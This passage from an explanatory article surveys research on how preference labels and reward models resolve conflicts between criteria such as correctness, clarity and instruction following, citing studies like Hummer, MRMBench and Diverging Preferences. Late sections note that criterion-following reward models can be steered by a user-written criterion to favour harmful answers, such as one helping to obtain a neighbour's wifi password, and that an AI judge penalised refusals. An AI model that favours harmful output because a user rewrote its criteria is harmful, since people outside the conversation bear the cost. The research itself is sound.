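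The format may particularly affect conflict pairs, though. In one example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the answers separately marked the dense one down for its density and for apparently not following the task. In another case, denser answers got higher ratings, but more accurate ones won comparisons. So the format can change which criterion people notice, but these examples don't show a consistent direction.

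Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on GPT-3.5's labels because they had too few human labels. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers by Alpaca 7B, and people judged the results against answers by an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared answers directly, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 45.1% with the reward model trained on comparisons and to 39.2% with the one trained on ratings. When the judges rated the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

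Each reward model therefore did better when the evaluation used the format it was trained on, although the ratings model's lead of 0.7 points is close to a tie. The pattern persisted when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs before training, so the difference in loss function doesn't explain it.

NVIDIA's DPO experiment fits this pattern. The annotators' choices did clearly better than converted ratings on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, which compare two answers. The two did almost equally well on MT-Bench, which scores answers one at a time. Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of each model to report, and this may have narrowed the gap on that benchmark. A developer who tests only with comparisons could overestimate the advantage of collecting comparisons.

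In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared models that score paintings. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, on its own judgements of unlabelled paintings and measured how well its scores correlated with the experts' ranking. The correlation was 0.504 before training, 0.557 after training on the model's own ratings, and 0.628 after training on majority votes from its own comparisons.

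The best result, 0.709, came from converting the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 before training. Models trained on plain majority votes ranked paintings fairly well but gave nearly all of them high scores in a narrow band. The test may favour comparisons, because Zhao and colleagues derived the experts' ranking mainly from comparisons. The training labels also came from a model rather than from people, whose errors may differ between formats in other ways.

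### Measuring conflict in the training data

None of these experiments measures how much the criteria pull against each other during training. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, proposed a measure called alignment dimension conflict. They first train a reward model on a whole dataset and record its accuracy uₛ on each criterion s. They then train a copy further on criterion i alone and record the new accuracies uᵢₛ. With n criteria, the measure is

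C = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ (1/(n − 1)) · Σₛ min(uᵢₛ − uₛ, 0)² ]

where the inner sum leaves out criterion i itself. Only losses count, and squaring them gives large losses more weight.

Suppose extra training on correctness lowers accuracy on clarity by 6 points and doesn't affect instruction following. The average squared loss is (36 + 0) / 2 = 18. If extra training on clarity lowers accuracy by 8 points on correctness and 2 on instruction following, the average is (64 + 4) / 2 = 34. If extra training on instruction following doesn't lower accuracy on either of the other criteria, the average is 0. The measure for the dataset is then (18 + 34 + 0) / 3, or about 17.

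Using Llama 2 7B, Wu and colleagues obtained scores of 85.0 for Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels and 67.2 for UltraFeedback. Their own dataset, Hummer, scored 14.4 with ordinary training and 11.0 when they also sampled more pairs from the criteria the model did worst on.

Hummer is built from UltraFeedback pairs that GPT-4 scored on six criteria, including accuracy, conciseness and depth. Each pair was assigned to the criterion on which its two answers differed most. If response B led A by three points on clarity but trailed it by one on correctness, the pair would become a clarity example that B wins, and the label would not record that A was more correct.

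This is itself a rule for resolving conflicts, because the criterion with the largest gap determines the label. It lowers the measured conflict partly by leaving out the other criteria. The measure also can't distinguish real conflict from forgetting, since a model trained further on one narrow kind of data may get worse at everything else even if the criteria are compatible.

With ordinary training, the reward model trained on Hummer scored 68.6 on RewardBench, against 68.3 for the one trained on UltraFeedback, although measured conflict was almost five times lower in Hummer. The extra sampling raised Hummer's score to 71.5. The comparison isn't exact, because Hummer is also smaller, with 46,000 pairs against 64,000. But it suggests that the way a dataset's criteria interact can change a great deal without much effect on this benchmark.

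In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to pick up superficial cues such as text format. Writing down in advance what counts as better for each pair improved the labels produced by language models and helped the developers avoid conflicting data. This gives some support to explicit rules, although these rules were written for individual pairs and did not set one fixed order of criteria.

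### Which criteria reward models capture

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that tests what a finished reward model has learned about each criterion. The researchers freeze the reward model and train a small classifier to predict, from the model's internal representation of a response, how people rated that response on harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. If the classifier succeeds, the representation contains information about that criterion.

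No reward model ranked near the top on all six criteria. In the easier version, which has two possible labels per criterion, RM-Gemma-2B slightly outscored GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B on helpfulness (71.7% against 71.1%) and correctness (74.5% against 72.6%). But it scored only 54.5% on harmlessness, while GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 90.9%. A developer looking only at an average score would miss this weakness.

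Some of the scores may be less informative than they seem. Five of the 16 models in the main comparison scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, the score a classifier would get by giving every response the more common label. The labels for five of the six criteria are HelpSteer's ratings, so they may also contain any halo effect in the original annotations.

A successful classifier also doesn't show that the reward depends on the criterion. A reward model can represent correctness accurately and still give it little weight when it conflicts with clarity. Huo and colleagues did find correlations above 0.8 between a reward model's MRMBench scores and the performance of language models trained with its rewards on the same criteria. But their ten reward models differed mainly in the amount of training data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and more data could improve both measures independently.

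Researchers have begun to score conflict pairs separately, though so far mostly for AI judges, which are general models prompted to compare outputs. *Multi-Crit* (2025) measures whether a judge picks different responses when two criteria conflict. A stricter measure in the same paper also requires the judge to pick the right response on both criteria. A reward model with one score would fail both measures, because it ranks the same response higher whatever the criterion. Developers could apply these measures to regression models that predict a score for each criterion.

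*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests 1,345 conflicts in which the judge receives exact scores on each criterion but no rule that settles the trade-off. Judges without step-by-step reasoning still picked an unsupported winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. In all 577 cases where the pick stayed the same after the responses swapped places, the judge picked the response that won on most criteria, although the instructions had ruled out deciding by majority vote. A reward model trained on such judges' labels could learn this voting rule even if no developer chose it.

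## Who should settle the conflict, and when?

Every annotation scheme gives someone the job of settling conflicts between criteria, even if the developer never thought about who that would be.

| Who decides | When | What a change of mind requires |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline author | Before labelling | New labels for the affected pairs, then retraining |
| Annotator | During labelling | New instructions and new labels, then retraining |
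| Developer | After labelling | New weights or a new rule, then retraining |
| User | While using the model | A new instruction, if the reward model can follow it |

A guideline author can consult doctors, lawyers and critics before labeling starts, and every annotator then applies the same rule. Annotators who decide while labeling can see both responses, so they can tell a dangerous error from a trivial one. A developer who decides after labeling can train a model, see how the trade-off affects it and try a different trade-off. Users know what they want the answer for. If someone asks why the sky is blue, only that person knows whether the explanation is for a physics class or a five-year-old.

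Developers can easily adjust to a user's change of mind only if they use the reward model to choose between finished outputs, as in best-of-N sampling. If they have already used reinforcement learning to train the language model to satisfy the old criterion, they have to train it again.

### Changing priorities after labelling

Suppose annotators compare responses under a strict order of instruction following, correctness and clarity. They rate response A 4, 4 and 2 on these criteria and response B 4, 3 and 5, so A wins on correctness. If the developer later decides to rank clarity above correctness, a short script can apply the new order to the stored ratings, and B wins. Response C, rated 4, 4 and 5, beats B under both orders. With only the stored labels, which record that A and C each beat B, the developer couldn't tell that only A's win should be reversed.

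It would help if annotators also recorded which criterion decided each pair. Labels decided by instruction following would stand, because it still comes first. So would labels decided by clarity, because those responses tied on the other criteria. Annotators would have to recheck only the pairs decided by correctness. These would be 16% of the total if the criteria were independent and all ratings from 1 to 5 were equally likely. If annotators gave only overall judgements, the developer wouldn't know what order they used, if any, and might have to relabel everything.

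Separate ratings let a developer reweight only the criteria that somebody rated. A developer who later cares about another quality, such as whether a response asks for clarification, will need new ratings. *CARMO* (2024) proves that for any finite list of criteria, there is some possible "true reward" that no weighted sum of those criteria predicts better than a constant guess. The theorem applies to good and bad lists, so it doesn't show that real users want something the usual lists miss.

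### How annotators use their discretion

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much a set of written principles leaves to annotators. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and asked GPT-4o which of two responses followed each one better. For every principle, the answer is the first response, the second or neither. A pair then falls into one of three groups:

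- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** two principles favour different responses.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

If we treat the three criteria in the earlier example as principles, they conflict over A and B, but their consensus favors C over B. An annotator who chose B over C would go against that consensus, which Buyl and colleagues call arbitrary.

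For conflicts, they count how often the annotator sides with each principle. They then give every principle c a weight w_c, chosen so that

P(annotator sides with c over c′) = σ(w_c − w_c′)

fits the counts as well as possible. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to principles instead of outputs. If annotators sided with correctness in 70% of its conflicts with clarity, and these were the only two principles, correctness would get a weight 0.85 higher. A principle that won every conflict would have an infinite weight, as the top criterion in a strict priority order should.

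Buyl and colleagues applied this to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, far below the 53.83% that Li and colleagues found in BeaverTails. The amount of conflict therefore depends heavily on the criteria and on how readily the judge declares a tie.

In Anthropic's data, annotators sided most with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and least with helpfulness, obedience and free speech. No principle won every conflict. The next table also covers reward models trained on these labels and general language models that had to pick the better response. Its last two columns show the share of principle pairs that a model ranked in the opposite order from the annotators.

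| Annotator | Against consensus, Anthropic | Against consensus, PKU | Opposite order, Anthropic | Opposite order, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
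| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward models learned an order of priority fairly close to the annotators', although nobody had written it down. This is good evidence that annotators still produce a rule when the trade-off is left to them, and that the reward model learns it.

The 28.9% figure is harder to interpret because a consensus can rest on a single principle while the other 20 are neutral. An annotator who went against that consensus may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o also made the principle judgements, which explains why it almost never disagreed with them.

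Buyl and colleagues also suggest, on weak evidence, that RLHF may fail to pass the annotators' priorities on to the language model. They asked the trained models to judge pairs and did not examine what the models wrote. Llama 3 8B already ranked 69.0% of the Anthropic pairs of principles in the opposite order before RLHF, and it went against the consensus so often that it may simply have been bad at answering the question.

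### Pairs that divide annotators

Different annotators may settle the same conflict differently. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied individual labels from MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and from HelpSteer2, where they inferred preferences from helpfulness ratings. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

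The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Main causes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
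| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers agreed only moderately when they assigned causes independently, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Still, they attributed a minority of the disagreements in both datasets to errors, so most probably aren't mistakes by careless annotators.

Some of these cases would remain unsettled under any priority order. One user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other printed a command prompt for the user's input. Annotators can agree that instruction following comes first and still disagree about what the instruction was, which only the user can settle.

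A reward model should ideally give two responses similar scores when people disagree about which is better, but Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't. For a regression model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the average gap between the two scores was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie.

They also tested whether a small gap in scores could identify diverging pairs. On a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1, the single-score reward models got between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's label instead of the combined label didn't fix this.

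Reward models that predict a spread of scores did better. The researchers' version reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred response about as accurately as the best single-score models. An earlier version by Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 0.549 and 0.573 but picked the preferred response much less accurately. Another model, which predicted the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These models would help a developer choose pairs to review, but they would miss many disputes.

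Benchmarks can also settle conflicts without anyone intending it. Zhang and colleagues used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark where an AI judge scores the answers. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the model that complied. A model would lose points for refusing in such cases, even if its developer's guidelines required it.

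### Does dropping disputed pairs remove errors?

Developers often drop pairs on which annotators disagree, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference. This makes sense if each pair has one right answer and disagreement comes from mistakes. But if annotators disagree because they weigh the criteria differently, dropping the pairs removes the conflicts that the annotation scheme was supposed to settle.

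In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend deciding how to treat disagreement by the type of task. Counting the words in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. Classifying a picture can be ambiguous even with good guidelines. Judging whether a remark is sexist depends on people's beliefs and experience, so disagreement is information worth keeping. They add that labels for subjective tasks also include careless mistakes, so not every label should be kept.

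Writing stricter guidelines until everyone agrees can produce labels that don't match ordinary judgment. Kraus and Kroll cite a study of television violence whose detailed definitions produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do.

Preference labels mix questions that have a right answer, such as whether response B contains an error, with questions that may not, such as how much the error matters. If annotators' separate ratings for correctness differ, somebody should check the facts before dropping the pair. If annotators differ only on which response is better, dropping the pair would hide a disagreement about how to weigh the criteria.

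If a disputed pair is dropped from the training data, the reward model will still score similar responses later, so the conflict gets settled by whatever trade-off the model learned from other pairs. Dropping disputed items from a benchmark, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, is safer because every benchmark item needs a defensible right answer.

### Stating the criterion first

Some researchers avoid part of the problem by naming a criterion and asking which response is better by that criterion. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that most preference questions have no answer until someone supplies the context, such as whether the person asking a medical question is a doctor.

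They split a reward model's error into two parts. Write Δ for the true lead of one response over another under the user's context c, and Δ̂ for the model's estimate. If the model guesses the context as ĉ, then

|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if given the right context, and the second comes from inferring the wrong one. Suppose the true lead is 2, and the model estimates 1.5 given the right context but −1 given the one it inferred. The two terms are then 0.5 and 2.5, so most of the error comes from the wrong inference and would disappear if the context were stated.

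To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the criterion reverses the preference. In one, two essays defend pineapple on pizza. The first is preferred if the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and the second if it is the effect on the food industry. People agreed with the intended answer in 97% of the 100 examples they checked. Agreement on preference labels is usually much lower, but the researchers had designed these examples to be clear.

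In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used human labels for text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote criteria for each item and then independently chose the better output under each criterion, with ties allowed. The researchers discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators couldn't agree on a winner. That left 3,725 labelled pairs, with agreement of 0.701 (Krippendorff's alpha).

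Annotators no longer have to weigh everything against everything else, but these losses show that it is difficult to write a criterion that is neither as vague as "good quality" nor so narrow that the winner is decided in advance. Even with a written criterion, people sometimes disagreed about which output met it.

In *DyCoRM*, Qian, Jia and colleagues (2026) had annotators choose the criteria as a group. One annotator proposed five criteria for a pair of images, and others edited the list until three people in a row left it unchanged. Annotators then compared the images on each criterion and overall. The researchers kept a label only if more than 70% of annotators agreed, leaving 23,378 image pairs and about 94,600 labeled criteria.

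The researchers acknowledge that collecting a separate preference for each criterion costs substantially more than collecting overall preferences. It also records conflicts that an overall label would hide. In their benchmark, the preference reverses depending on the criterion in 35.4% of cases, though they deliberately sought out such cases.

### Do reward models follow a changed criterion?

Without a stated criterion, a reward model has to infer what the user cares about, and a better general model doesn't necessarily do this better. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models on subjective everyday requests. Their scores on RewardBench 2, a more objective test, ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%, but on the everyday requests they all scored between 60.0% and 68.7%.

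Adding the criterion to a reward model's input helps. On Pitis and colleagues' reversal examples, it raised an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 51.0% to 86.7%, and a version trained on such examples reached 98.5%. The trained version reached only 78.7% on a dataset that wasn't built around reversals.

The same researchers also told models to look for bad examples and rate poor responses higher. The ordinary reward model still preferred the original winner in 64.8% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, down from 77.6% without the instruction. The specially trained version preferred the original winner in 51.8% of pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo in 39.3%. All three did so less often with the instruction, but none reversed its preferences completely.

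Jin and colleagues also found that models tend towards a default preference. They first recorded which output a model preferred when given no criterion. When the stated criterion favoured the other output, accuracy was 26.32% lower for GPT-4o mini and 18.50% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when the criterion matched the model's preference. Training on examples with written criteria raised the score of their own reward model from 58.7% to 65.4%, and from 54.9% to 75.3% on text alone.

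Qian and colleagues compared models on one criterion, on several together and on overall preference.

| Model | One criterion | Several criteria | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, trained on overall preferences | 51.1% | 48.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5, as a judge | 58.8% | 57.6% | 65.5% |
| DyCoRM, trained with criteria | 69.7% | 66.2% | 79.1% |

HPSv3 predicted overall preferences well but did poorly at predicting preferences on a specific criterion. The comparison is a little unfair to HPSv3, because the researchers could only add the criterion to the image prompt, a format the model hadn't been trained on. But a developer trying to reuse an existing reward model would face the same problem.

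Training a model to follow one criterion also doesn't teach it to balance several. When Qian and colleagues left out training examples with several criteria, accuracy on single criteria stayed at about 70%, but accuracy on multiple criteria fell from 66.2% to 62.1%. In one failure, the prompt described a carpenter's hands at work. The model chose an image with striking hands, but people preferred the other image once they considered every criterion. A user who asks for both accuracy and clarity without ranking them leaves the model to weigh them.

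The user could also rank the criteria. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes reward models that take a written principle along with each request, and the principle may combine several criteria in order of priority. A user or developer could reverse the order by editing a sentence, provided the model followed the edited principle.

### Which criteria should stay fixed?

The main objection to letting users set the criteria is that safety often concerns other people. One prompt in Omni-Reward is a question about how to find the password for a neighbour's wifi. The annotator's criterion is that the response should strongly discourage unethical behaviour, but a user who wanted the password could write the opposite. The better a reward model is at following criteria, the more reliably it would then favour the harmful answer.

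Some tests even give higher scores for this. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* uses example preferences in place of a written criterion. One of its tests takes examples from a safety dataset, reverses the preference in a share of them, and measures whether the model follows the reversed preference on the same share of new pairs. If every example were reversed, a model would have to follow the reversed preference every time to get a perfect score. This is a sensible test of control, but it shows why the user shouldn't always have that control.

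Models don't fully follow an instruction to prefer bad responses, but a developer can't rely on this as a safeguard because the same models also don't fully follow legitimate criteria.

A better approach is for the developer to set fixed cut-offs on some criteria and let the user's criterion decide only between responses that both pass or both fail. If a question about a drug dose required a score of at least 4 for correctness, response A would beat B however much the user valued clarity. The check should run separately from the model that reads the user's criterion, so that nothing the user writes can change it.

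Many of the disputes in MultiPref concerned two responses that both refused, for example whether a refusal should criticise the user or suggest professional help. This suggests that a developer could decide when the model refuses and let users influence how it does so. Deciding whether to refuse is harder, because annotators disagreed about that too and the decision can affect people outside the conversation.

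Choosing a criterion doesn't remove all discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that applying even a single principle, such as rejecting cruelty, can require judgement. They suggest borrowing from the courts, where judges apply broad principles to unforeseen cases but are subject to review. For preference data, that would mean recording contested decisions and the reasons for them, so that someone other than the original annotator can check them and change the rule.
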